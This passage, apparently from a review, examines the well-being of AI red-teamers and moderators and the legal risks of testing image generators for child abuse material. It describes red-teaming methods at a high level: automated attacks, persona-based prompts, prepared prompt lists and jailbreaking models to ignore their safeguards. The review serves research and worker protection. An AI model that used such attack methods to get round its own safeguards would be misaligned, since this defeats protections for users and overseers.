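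Opt-outs are more useful when testers lose nothing by using them, as in Kim and colleagues' study. Even then, opting out can be hard for a tester who worries about seeming weak or leaving the work to a colleague. Only one of the study's 20 participants stopped early, so this doesn't prove that the other 19 were comfortable.

Employers could also change what counts as success. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants succeeded only when a chatbot insulted their group, which left some of them both proud and hurt. The researchers propose also crediting testers for collecting good replies, such as a refusal that explains what is wrong with a stereotype. This would give testers something pleasant to look for, and developers could use the replies to improve their models. Nobody has tested whether the change reduces distress, and testers who earned credit for safe replies might have less reason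 to keep attacking the model.

### Blurred and grey images

Facebook lets its moderators blur disturbing images or view them in greyscale. This is meant to weaken their reactions by hiding the colour of blood or the details of an injury. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments and found no benefit.

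In the first experiment, 309 American crowdworkers looked at 32 images and decided whether each broke rules modelled on Facebook's. Most were disturbing, including images of dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. The researchers randomly assigned 103 people to see the originals, 104 to see them in greyscale and 102 to see them blurred. The blur was light enough that people could still tell what was happening.

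Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily, as a measure of intrusive memories.

All three groups felt worse after the task, by similar amounts. Under the researchers' statistical assumptions, the results for mood and anxiety were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the filters made no difference than if they made one. The blurred group reported about 42% more intrusive memories than those who saw the originals, but the confidence interval ran from 6% fewer to 112% more, so blurring could have made intrusive memories more frequent or had no effect.

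One possible explanation is that people imagined what they could not see. Those with blurred images said they put a lot of effort into picturing the missing details, while those with grey images said they put some effort into picturing the colours. But Lewitzka and colleagues asked the two groups different questions, so they can't conclude that imagination cancelled out the benefit of the filters.

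Real moderators can choose whether to use a filter, so the second experiment gave 365 people a choice. About 70% chose the originals, and half of them said they wanted to judge the images accurately. The 110 people who chose a filter did no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. They found their intrusive memories more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people were more likely to choose a filter.

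Even so, 68% of those who chose grey and 51% of those who chose blurring said it had made the images less upsetting. Apparently, people can believe a measure has protected them when their other answers show no sign that it did. Employers who evaluate support by asking staff whether it helped could easily make the same mistake.

The filters did not seem to make people less accurate. Participants in every group correctly identified, on average, more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations. But the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three of these 14 wrong, so the comparison could have missed people who struggled because of the blur.

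Earlier studies had more encouraging results. Lewitzka and colleagues describe one by Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan in which real moderators worked with unmodified images for two weeks and then with filtered ones for two more. Positive feelings increased among the 76 who used grey images and decreased among the 37 who used blurred ones, and negative feelings did not change in either group. The moderators knew they were trying something new, which could have affected their answers. In a study by Das and colleagues, people who could adjust the blur with a slider had more positive feelings than people with no blur, but people with a fixed blur did not, so control over each image may matter more than the filter.

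The 2026 experiments can't rule out a benefit for professionals. Only about 6% of participants reported any moderation experience, and the procedure took around 35 minutes, used still images and measured only immediate effects. A filter that has no effect in half an hour might conceivably help someone who looks at thousands of images a month, but employers have no good evidence that it does.

Filters are even less promising for testers who work with text. Showing a threat in grey doesn't change its meaning, and blurring it enough to hide the meaning would make it impossible to grade. Readers also have to imagine the scene themselves from the start. A red-teamer who has just prompted a model for a description of abuse knows what to expect, so briefly hiding the reply would conceal little. Filters could be more useful for testing image generators, although a tester who has to judge how realistic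 an image looks would still need to see the original.

### De-roling and debriefing

Actors have routines for returning to themselves after a difficult role, and Pendse and colleagues think red-teamers should adopt them. These include de-roling, which means deliberately separating oneself from the character, and debriefing, which means talking with others about how it felt to play the part. A tester who has spent an hour writing as a child abuser might do both before going home.

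One technique is for red-teamers to think of the character they are playing as a separate person. Drama teachers sometimes tell actors to imagine the character as a friend who has lent them certain traits. Few red-teamers would want to think of a white supremacist as a friend, so Pendse and colleagues suggest imagining him as a coworker instead. Red-teamers can then attribute the cruel ideas to the character rather than to their own imagination.

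Actors also benefit from leaving the stage for another room. Many red-teamers work at home on one computer, so they would need a digital version of this, such as a separate username, computer profile or chat application for testing. Some journalists use a small ritual before and after they watch violent footage, such as imagining that they are putting on a raincoat or that bulletproof glass stands between them and the screen.

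These routines take little time and are unlikely to do much harm, but the support for them comes from theatre and journalism. Pendse and colleagues cite no trial in which red-teamers who de-roled did better than those who didn't. A company could easily run such a trial by randomly assigning half its testers to spend ten minutes de-roling after each session, then asking all of them about intrusive thoughts a few weeks later.

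Kim and colleagues offered participants a five-minute breathing exercise and at least five minutes' rest after the task, then interviewed them about the experience. In a debriefing, the researchers explained the purpose of the study, told participants that discomfort was normal, and encouraged them to see prejudice as society's problem and not as a personal failing. But the researchers gave the last questionnaires before this aftercare, so they measured the rise in distress without it, and nobody knows how much it helped.

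Red-teamers can also continue debriefing with colleagues. Pendse and colleagues propose paying current or former moderators to support red-teamers, because they would understand the work without a long explanation. They also suggest that companies employ someone who knows red-teaming culture and can notice when a tester is struggling, as some newsrooms do for journalists.

They propose a professional organisation for contractors who have no permanent colleagues, similar to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The organisation could negotiate paid time for debriefing and help members get health insurance. Actors can qualify for SAG-AFTRA's insurance by earning about $27,540 or working a little over 100 days, which need not be consecutive. A similar rule would suit red-teamers who move from one short contract to the next.

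### Resilience training

Savio and colleagues' study of TaskUs moderators is the longest evaluation of psychological support discussed here. TaskUs gave its moderators regular sessions during paid working time, and 80–90% attended. Coaches and mental health professionals ran the sessions with games, role play and discussion. They covered topics such as calming the nervous system, using music, creating a sense of safety and kinder self-talk.

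The researchers surveyed 311 moderators at six-month intervals between May 2022 and November 2023, but followed no individual for the full 18 months. The 131 people who completed a final survey had been in the job for about two months at their first survey and under 14 months at their last, so they were followed for an average of 11 months.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
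| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Compassion satisfaction, or pleasure in helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 35.1 | 34.9 |

Secondary traumatic stress rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. Burnout also rose slightly, and both resilience and compassion satisfaction fell slightly. Average scores for burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed within the questionnaire's low range.

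Savio and colleagues interpret the stable trauma scores as a sign that the training protected people. But the study had no comparison group, and scores might have stayed stable without the training, either because people had got used to the job or because TaskUs had hired people who were likely to cope. The first survey also came up to three months after moderators started, so any harm from their first weeks would already have been part of the baseline.

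The researchers point out that these moderators scored higher on resilience than ambulance staff or American combat troops had in other studies. This is weak evidence that the training worked, because the moderators scored highest at the first survey, when they had received the least training, and they had been hired through a process meant to select resilient people.

Drop-out is another problem. The other 180 moderators did not complete a third survey, and the researchers can't tell whether they had left the company, declined to answer, or started too late to reach it. The published averages imply that these 180 averaged about 19.4 for burnout at the second survey, compared with 17.7 for those who remained. Losing the more burned-out group probably makes the final results look better than they should.

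All the authors worked for TaskUs, which also ran the programme and employed the participants. The authors had no role in delivering the training, promised moderators that their answers would not affect their jobs, and reported the results that looked bad for the company. Still, moderators may have hesitated to tell their employer's researchers that they were struggling, and an independent team would have had less reason to describe unchanged scores as evidence of protection.

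Savio and colleagues argue that a control group would have been unethical because it would have meant withholding support from people at risk. This argument would be stronger if anyone had shown that the training worked. A company could also run a fair test without denying anyone help. For example, it could give everyone counselling and randomly choose which teams start the training first. It could also compare two programmes, as Savio and colleagues suggest.

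### Why testers leave counselling unused

Many employers offer counselling that some staff never use, even though they may need it. Some moderators feared upsetting the counsellor or didn't trust them to keep what they said confidential. Pendse and colleagues also mention some who preferred to leave work at work and didn't want to describe the material again.

Some workers can't get the help they want. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator who lacked adequate health insurance and had to ask permanent staff to cover the cost of a psychiatric appointment. Others may be offered counselling but have no time to attend, as the Sama workers in Kenya reported. In these cases, low use would be a sign that the service wasn't reaching people who needed it.

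A lack of reported distress after a session is just as hard to interpret. None of Kim and colleagues' participants reported lasting distress, but people who feel ashamed may not contact the researchers who watched them become upset.

High use of counselling doesn't prove that it works. Spence and colleagues found no significant link between using mental health services and lower distress, but distressed people may be more likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit. Moderators with access to services were less distressed, but companies that offer counselling may be better employers in other ways.

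A company could check whether its counselling meets the need by commissioning an independent survey of testers' symptoms, whether they have used the service and, if not, why. Low use would be reassuring only if the testers who weren't using the service were healthy.

Pendse and colleagues recommend making support independent of the employer and explaining clearly what the counsellor will keep confidential. They also suggest journaling and other exercises for testers who don't want to talk about what they have read. These proposals directly address moderators' complaints, but it is still unclear whether they would lead more people to get help or to feel better.

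### What developers say they provide

In OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red-teaming, Ahmad and colleagues recognise the risk of psychological harm. Pendse and colleagues note that the paper says testers should have mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. This policy statement doesn't show how many testers received counselling, whether contractors were eligible, or how many hours anyone spent on disturbing material.

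The dispute over counselling at Sama shows why a developer that relies on contractors would need to check what support they actually provide, ideally by asking the workers.

Anthropic's 2022 paper describes the precautions the company took in a particular study, which is better evidence of its practice than a general promise. Before and during the project, Ganguli and colleagues tried the red-teaming and reviewing themselves and repeatedly changed the interface to reduce the risk to workers. Workers could contact them by email or Slack. The company also surveyed its reviewers, but the survey could not show which precautions helped.

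That study had an informal, internal ethics review, whereas Kim and colleagues had approval from their university's review board. An outside board might have asked for a comparison group or a later follow-up.

Anthropic collected its data between November 2021 and June 2022, and OpenAI's paper dates from 2024, so neither document shows what the companies' employees and contractors receive now. A developer could show this by publishing how many testers it offered support to, how many used it, how many turned down an assignment, and whether those who did were still paid. TaskUs's attendance figure of 80–90% is a small example of such evidence. It shows that most moderators will go to support sessions when their employer pays for the time, but not whether the sessions helped them.

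## Using automated tools to reduce human exposure

Automated red-teaming uses AI models or scripts to generate adversarial prompts and often to grade the replies. It could protect testers because they would read fewer abusive replies. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of three common arguments for automation, along with saving money and testing on a larger scale.

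The aims of reducing exposure and running more tests can conflict. A company that uses software to replace hours of human testing will probably reduce exposure, but one that uses it to run far more tests with the same staff may not. Exposure also depends heavily on which steps the software takes over.

| Step | What software can do | What a person may still see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing prompts | Generate prompts from instructions, or vary existing ones | Instructions, examples and any prompts they edit |
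| Running prompts | Send them and continue the conversation | Usually nothing |
| Grading replies | Score each reply for harm | Replies that the software can't classify |
| Checking the grades | Compare the grades of several models | A sample of replies, many of them harmless |
| Reading the worst cases | Sort and summarise them | The full text of the most serious replies |

Running prompts is the easiest step to automate. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to obtain harmful replies from two models, and nobody had to go through the attempts one at a time.

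### Writing the prompts

Even when a model writes the prompts, someone has to tell it what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published works on red-teaming, 38 describing manual exercises and 190 describing automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words, and some contained examples of harmful behaviour that a person would have had to write or choose. But people write much less this way than they would by playing a malicious user all day.

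A simpler form of automation is to send a model a prepared list of prompts. Two red-teamers in Zhang and colleagues' AURA interviews described doing this and then evaluating the replies. One of them found it reassuring that the prompts were not their own.

Testers may find it easier to use prompts from a list than to write their own, even though the model's replies are no milder, because a prompt people write themselves seems to reveal something about them. A tester who thinks of a cruel request may wonder what kind of person could think of it. Using a list also divides responsibility, because the tester only carries out somebody else's plan.

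If this explanation is right, a list should reduce testers' shame about what they imagine more than their distress at what the model writes. It might do little for a tester who thinks producing the material is wrong, since they still have to make the model generate it. The burden may also pass to whoever wrote the list, unless a model wrote it.

Testers can also distance themselves from prompts by writing about someone else. In *PersonaTeaming*, 11 industry practitioners spent about half an hour using a tool that rewrites test prompts to suit a character. All but one based a character on themselves, often mentioning hobbies such as cooking or hiking. When they wrote in the third person, they tended to invent people with special skills, such as a spy who spoke three languages.

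Participants were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful when writing in the first person. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back", and found that the third person felt more like an experiment. The researchers suggest that future tools could let testers switch between first and third person to protect their well-being. They also warn that prompts written as invented characters may be less like what real users would write.

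The study did not measure distress, and people can hold back without being upset. The characters also differed in more than grammar. A spy may be easier to imagine doing something terrible than a software developer who likes rock climbing. A tester who feels less inhibited may also push the model further and so read worse replies.

Participants still did some of the writing themselves. Editing the tool's prompts by hand made up about a third of everything they did in the study, more than any other activity. The tool also sometimes made a first-person character much nastier than the participant had written it. One participant described a product designer, and the tool wrote a prompt in the designer's voice asking for a speech that undermined the needs of disabled people. The participant was pleasantly surprised because the prompt worked, but another tester might be disturbed to see "I" used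 in such a request.

AI help with writing prompts can also increase the amount of harmful text a person sees. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to test a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI assistance, which included suggested prompts, and 12 minutes without it. With assistance, 51 of the students' 310 attacks succeeded, compared with 11 of 248 without it.

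The students were looking for failures such as unsupported health claims about a supplement, which are unlikely to distress anyone. But if the same tools worked equally well in a test for violent abuse, the tester would have nearly five times as many abusive replies to read in the same 12 minutes. Park and colleagues deliberately had people read the chatbot's replies because they thought this required human judgement. This is a good reason, but it means that testers still have to read any harmful replies, even though the system automates much of the surrounding work.

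### Grading replies and checking the grades

Software can save people the most reading at the grading stage. To test how instructions affect the results of red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues had a model carry out 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacks produced 20,812 usable replies, too many to review by hand, so another model scored each one for harm. At one minute per reply, a person would have needed almost 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks.

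Automation did not spare people all of those hours of exposure, because without it the researchers would probably have run a much smaller experiment. The software classified about 17% of the replies, roughly 3,600, as successful attacks, and someone could still have read those.

A person checking the software's grades needs to read a sample of the replies it passed as well as some that it flagged. The flagged replies can reveal false alarms, but any harmful replies that the software missed will be among those it passed. Most of the passed replies will be dull, so reading them is one of the less distressing jobs in red-teaming.

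Models can do some of the checking. In the study of the two Anthropic models, a panel of three other models rejudged every apparent success by majority vote. This should catch many random errors, but it is less useful when all three models make the same mistake, for example because none recognises a new slur. People would still have to find out how often that happens.

Human checking also becomes less useful if people trust the software too much. In Park and colleagues' study, students chose the same problem category as the software in 264 of 275 cases and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student felt less connected to these reports and "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

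A tester who grades descriptions of abuse might welcome that detachment, for the same reason that a prepared prompt can be a relief. But a tester who barely reads the reply can't correct the grade. Some of the protection may therefore come from doing the job badly, and a company that measured only its testers' distress would mistake this for success.

The students had reason to be more sceptical, because the software flagged a problem in 275 of their 310 attempts, while the researchers counted only 51 attacks as successful. The two figures may reflect different standards, but several students also complained that the software flagged harmless replies.

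### Reading the worst cases

Feffer and colleagues recruited no human testers for their experiment, but they encountered accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read some of the results. They disclose this in a statement on researcher well-being and write that "Automation does not remove humans from the loop". They believe that people who review automated results face exposure similar to that of manual red-teamers.

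The statement shows that automation had not removed the exposure, but not how the researchers felt afterwards. They also did not compare how much disturbing text reviewers and manual red-teamers read. Reviewers had at least one advantage, because they didn't have to play the person asking for that text.

Automated tools can make exposure worse by removing the harmless replies that used to separate the disturbing ones. Suppose a tester reads 200 replies a day, of which 20 are disturbing. After the company introduces automated grading, the tester reads only 100 flagged replies, of which 60 are disturbing. Their reading time has halved, but they see three times as many disturbing replies.

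Whether an automated tool leaves a tester better off depends on what causes the harm. Research on content moderators links distress more clearly to how often people see distressing material than to hours of exposure, so employers shouldn't judge a tool only by the hours it saves.

Software could also make the remaining cases easier to bear by warning testers what a reply contains, spreading the worst replies across a team, or keeping anyone from getting many in a row. Content workers in Zhang and colleagues' survey rated both automatic warnings and automatic verification 3.9 out of 5 for usefulness, on average. About a third had no access to automatic verification.

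Engineers may be able to fix a problem from a written summary, so that only one person has to read the full reply. However, the four industry practitioners who tried Park and colleagues' system wanted to know how each failure had happened and whether the attack would still work after a fix. They might have to open the original conversation to find out.

In a 2025 essay, Zhang and colleagues suggest using software to redraw realistic images in an artistic style. This would hide more than a light blur does, but blurring failed to reduce distress in some experiments, which is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

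### Pressure on the people who remain

The essay also warns that red-teaming could repeat the history of content moderation. Social media companies wanted automation to cut costs and process more posts. Moderators then had to work faster without more support, which may have contributed to high turnover and lawsuits. Automated systems can also wrongly flag acceptable posts, including posts about LGBTQ+ topics, and people have to review these posts.

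The comparison with content moderation is useful but imperfect. The amount of material in a moderation queue depends on users, but an AI company decides how many tests to run and can stop when its reviewers have enough to read. If automation overwhelms a red team, that will be partly because managers chose to run more tests than their staff could check.

Red-teamers were already worried about their workload when the AURA researchers interviewed them in 2023. One said their team was "always overbooked", and another didn't know how they would keep up with the growing volume. Other content workers welcomed tools that might reduce their exposure. Few seemed to fear losing their jobs, and one was confident that "no amount of automation" could do the nuanced parts of the work. Models have improved a lot since then, so workers might be less confident now.

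Automation can also make it harder to argue for counselling and paid recovery time. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from the well-being of those who do it. If a company describes its testing as automated, the engineer who reads the 50 worst replies each week may not count as a red-teamer, and the company may not think to offer them the support red-teamers need.

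A smaller team might save enough money to pay for better care, but its members would have fewer colleagues to talk to about the work. Employers could avoid part of the problem by basing support on how much disturbing material a person reads, whatever their job title.

### How much testing is automated in late 2026

There seems to be no published figure for the share of red-teaming now done by software. About 83% of the works in Feffer and colleagues' review were about automated methods, but this doesn't measure what companies do. The researchers searched specifically for automated red-teaming, and academics have more reason to publish a new method than a company has to publish a routine manual test. The researchers also counted a paper about software that ran once the same as a paper about an exercise involving thousands of people.

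Companies' own documents show that they combine automated and human testing. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers, as well as internal and external testing. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI says that some of the difficult requests it used came from human red-teamers. Automation is widespread, but Meta's project with contractors shows that it has not ended manual testing.

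The effect on testers is even less certain because no published study appears to have measured whether automation improves their well-being. Park and colleagues name psychological harm as a reason to automate, but they designed their system mainly to test more widely, and their survey asked students about strategies and useful features, not distress. *PersonaTeaming* reports that some practitioners found its tool enjoyable, and one said it felt "less like adversarial work and more like collaborative brainstorming". The practitioners used it for only half an hour, always after two other methods, so practice or novelty could explain some of their enthusiasm.

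Researchers still treat how to expand red-teaming while protecting the people who do it as an open question. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the subject. A company with a large red team could help answer the question by giving new automated tools to a random half of its testers for a few months. It would need to record both the testers' symptoms and how many disturbing replies each of them read. Without that count, it couldn't tell whether testers were reading fewer disturbing replies or only spending less time on them.

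## Legal risk from generating illegal sexual content in tests

The obvious way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is to prompt it for some. But if the model generates any, the tester may have committed a crime, and nobody can know beforehand whether it will.

Good motives give testers limited legal protection. CSAM offences usually depend on whether someone knowingly made or kept an image, and their reason for doing so is at best a defence they can raise after being charged. A careful test also makes knowledge easy to prove, because a red-teamer with a written plan for obtaining an illegal image can't say it was an accident, as someone who got one while testing for violence could.

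The steps after generation add to the legal risk. If the output is CSAM, saving it for grading is possession, and sending it to a colleague may be distribution. Automating the test doesn't remove the risk. A script that deletes an image before anyone sees it would spare the tester distress, but making the image may already be an offence.

The law depends on what the model produces and where the tester is.

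| Output | US federal law | UK law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual image of a recognisable real child | Illegal to possess or distribute | Illegal to make, possess or distribute |
| Realistic sexual image of a child who doesn't exist | Illegal to make or distribute, at least if obscene; possession at home is disputed | Illegal to make, possess or distribute |
| Sexual story about a child | Not CSAM, but sending it can be a crime if it is obscene | Not CSAM, but publishing it can be a crime if it is obscene |
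| Sexual image of a real adult who hasn't consented | Illegal to publish | Illegal to make or share in England and Wales |

People who test chatbots therefore face much less legal risk than people who test image generators. For example, the conversations about child sexual assault that the Scale AI taskers describe would not usually be CSAM. Testers can avoid breaking the law on images of adults by using photographs of a consenting colleague, but they can't do the same for images of children, because a child can't legally consent.

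### United States

The federal child pornography statutes cover images whose production involved a real child, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" those of a real child. Possession generally carries up to 10 years in prison, and distribution carries five to 20 years.

It is uncertain how far these statutes can reach when no real child is involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an earlier ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made with real children. Congress responded in 2003 with the "indistinguishable" wording and a separate offence, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which covers making, distributing or possessing obscene images of minors, even if the minors do not exist.

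A work is obscene only if, among other things, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value taken as a whole. A red-teamer could argue that a test image has scientific value. But a court might judge the image itself and ignore why someone had generated it, and few testers would want to be the first to try this argument in court.

The most important recent case is the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sent such material to a minor. They conceded that the images in the charges showed no real child. In August 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing obscene images, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The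 charges of producing and distributing the images remain.

This ruling gives testers very little protection, because their legal risk begins when they produce an image, usually for an employer and on a company's systems. The decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it may not last. The judges had concerns about the precedents they had to follow, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, has called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

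Federal law provides a narrow defence for people who had fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This might help a tester who gets one by accident. But the defence applies only to possession, and a systematic test could easily produce more than two images.

Online providers that learn of apparent child pornography must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), although they don't have to search for it. Riana Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some but not all AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and predicts that platforms will report everything. This is understandable because moderators can't easily tell whether a realistic image shows a real child. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026),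 an article from the National Association of Attorneys General, says that reports to NCMEC involving generative AI rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to 400,000 in 2025. Leaked test images would add to the material investigators have to sort through.

Providers must also preserve reported material for a year. The law limits their liability for reporting and storing it, but not for deliberately generating it.

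None of these federal statutes exempts testing of AI models. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create an exemption. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes her 2025 proposal for a safe harbour, which would protect companies' employees and contractors from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Thorn, a child safety organisation, told Tech Policy Press that legal uncertainty keeps it from doing more red-teaming.

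Pfefferkorn repeated her call in the *New York Times* in January 2026, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes a passage in which she argued that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

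There seems to be no public record of a US prosecutor charging someone for red-teaming a model in good faith, so the risk of prison for a company's tester is probably small. But the penalties are so severe that a company's lawyers might forbid the test anyway. The children whom better safeguards would have protected may then suffer the most harm.

Even with a federal safe harbour, testers could face charges under state laws on AI-generated CSAM unless Congress overrode those laws for authorised tests. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, but Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, reads it as leaving these laws alone.

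### United Kingdom

UK law treats a realistic image the same whether or not the child in it exists. Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that the constitutional argument in *Anderegg* has no real British counterpart.

English law already has some defences, but they fit testing poorly. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an indecent image of a child, but not to making one. A person who makes one can argue that it was necessary for preventing, detecting or investigating crime. A red-teamer might try this defence, but would have to persuade a court that generating the image was necessary when other kinds of test were available. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for such material (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord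 Davies detailing government amendments*).

On 12 November 2025, the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to address this. The bill already contained a power to authorise tests of CSAM image generators. The amendment extended that power to tests for advice on grooming children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent.

The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and its testing provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 111 lets the government write regulations that create defences for people it has authorised, but it doesn't protect any testers until both Houses of Parliament approve those regulations. As of early December 2026, no such regulations appear to exist. If that is right, a company that generates CSAM in a test has no more protection than it had before the Act.

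The Act doesn't list who may become an authorised tester. The UK Government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes CSAM online. The Home Office could also authorise its own staff. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects only "a small number of organisations" to qualify. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations.

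The Act allows the government to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover its costs, but it doesn't require counselling, limits on exposure or any other support for testers. AISI says it will work with the Home Office and outside experts on safeguards to stop images leaking, define what testers may do and protect researchers' well-being. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister promised rigorous oversight and mandatory operational safeguards. The government hasn't yet published the conditions, so it's unclear whether an authorised tester will have a right to refuse an assignment or see a psychologist.

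Authorisation could also expose testers to a new liability. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says the regulations may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for authorised testers to break their conditions, because the material is too sensitive to rely on administrative penalties alone. The wording of any such offence will matter, since a tester who breaks a storage rule by mistake shouldn't face the same threat of prosecution as one who takes images home.

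The planned defence also covers some offences involving text. Possessing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children is already a crime in the UK, so a red-teamer who gets a chatbot to write grooming advice and saves the reply could be at legal risk without generating any image. The 2026 Act lists this offence among those for which the government can create a testing defence.

Section 72 of the Act, not yet in force by August 2026, could create another problem. It will make it a crime in England and Wales to possess a program made or adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Ordinary image generators should fall outside this offence because their developers made them for other purposes. But a researcher studying a version that offenders had modified would risk prosecution for possessing it. The offence includes a defence for people acting to prevent or investigate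 crime, which might cover some research, and the testing regulations could provide a clearer one.

Since June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made an organisation guilty of an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within their authority. If the head of a safety team orders an illegal test, the company may be guilty along with the manager and the person who typed the prompt.

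The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the government's plan did not go far enough. The Act allows testing but doesn't require companies to do it. AISI acknowledges that tests before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that offenders can download and run on their own computers.

### European Union

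The main EU law is Directive 2011/93/EU, which requires member states to criminalise making and possessing CSAM, including realistic images. It applies to conduct "without right", which allows member states to provide defences for scientific and similar purposes. States may also choose not to punish someone who makes realistic images only for private use, if they used no real child or actual CSAM and there is no risk of the images spreading. This exception is similar to the result in *Anderegg*, and it likewise doesn't help someone who tests models for an employer.

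Protection therefore depends on national law. Germany punishes generating, possessing and distributing CSAM, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026). A British authorisation wouldn't protect a developer's staff in Berlin, and a developer with testers in several EU countries would need to check the law in each.

### Testing without making the images

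AISI says most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods" because direct tests are so risky. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, reflects the same problem. It asks red-teamers to imitate real offenders' behavior while staying within the law.

Developers can check a model's training data for CSAM with software that compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at most of the files. In 2023, Stanford researchers used such methods to find more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators. In 2025, US senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, to encourage developers to screen their data.

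Fingerprints identify only images that investigators have already catalogued. More importantly, a dataset without CSAM is worth having, but a model trained on it might still be able to produce CSAM, because image generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training data.

Testers can also use legal content to check a model's abilities separately. They might check whether it can depict children in ordinary scenes and whether it can produce sexual images of consenting or fictional adults. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but these tests don't show whether it would, how good the result would be, or whether its safeguards would stop it. It is more reassuring if the model can't produce sexual images at all, though someone who can download it might train it to do so.

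A harmless substitute can provide better evidence about a model's ability to combine concepts. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) studied whether removing pictures of children from a model's training data could prevent it from producing CSAM. The researchers used a child wearing glasses in place of an illegal image. Their filters missed some children, and models trained on the filtered data could still produce the substitute, though they needed a few more attempts than a model trained on unfiltered data. Further training on pictures of children made the substitute easier to produce.

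This is a clever design because anyone can legally repeat it and look at the results. It is good evidence that removing children from training data is a weak defence on its own. However, a company's model may also have safeguards triggered by sexual content but not by glasses, which the substitute can't test.

A third approach is to test a classifier separately from the image generator. Classifiers are programs that label text or images, and companies use them to block dangerous requests or replies. Testers can send requests to the disconnected classifier and count how many it blocks. This is probably the safest way to test that safeguard, although the requests may still be distressing to write.

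The test can't show whether the generator would have refused a request that the classifier missed, produced something harmless or produced CSAM. Classifiers that check images are harder to evaluate because researchers need illegal images to measure how many the classifier misses, and very few organisations may legally hold them. An image classifier may also do well on images of young children but badly on images of teenagers, whose age even a person may be unable to judge.

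These tests are still useful, especially together. A company that finds no known CSAM in its data, blocks nearly all dangerous requests and prevents its model from making any sexual images has probably reduced the risk a lot. But a company that says its model "passed" child safety testing should say which tests it ran, since it may never have tested the most important thing, which is whether the model can produce CSAM.

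### Independent researchers

Researchers outside AI companies face all of these risks and some others. Companies' rules often forbid the behaviour that red-teamers need to test. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* gives the example of jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Companies don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. A company that detects an attempt may close the researcher's account, which could end a project halfway through.

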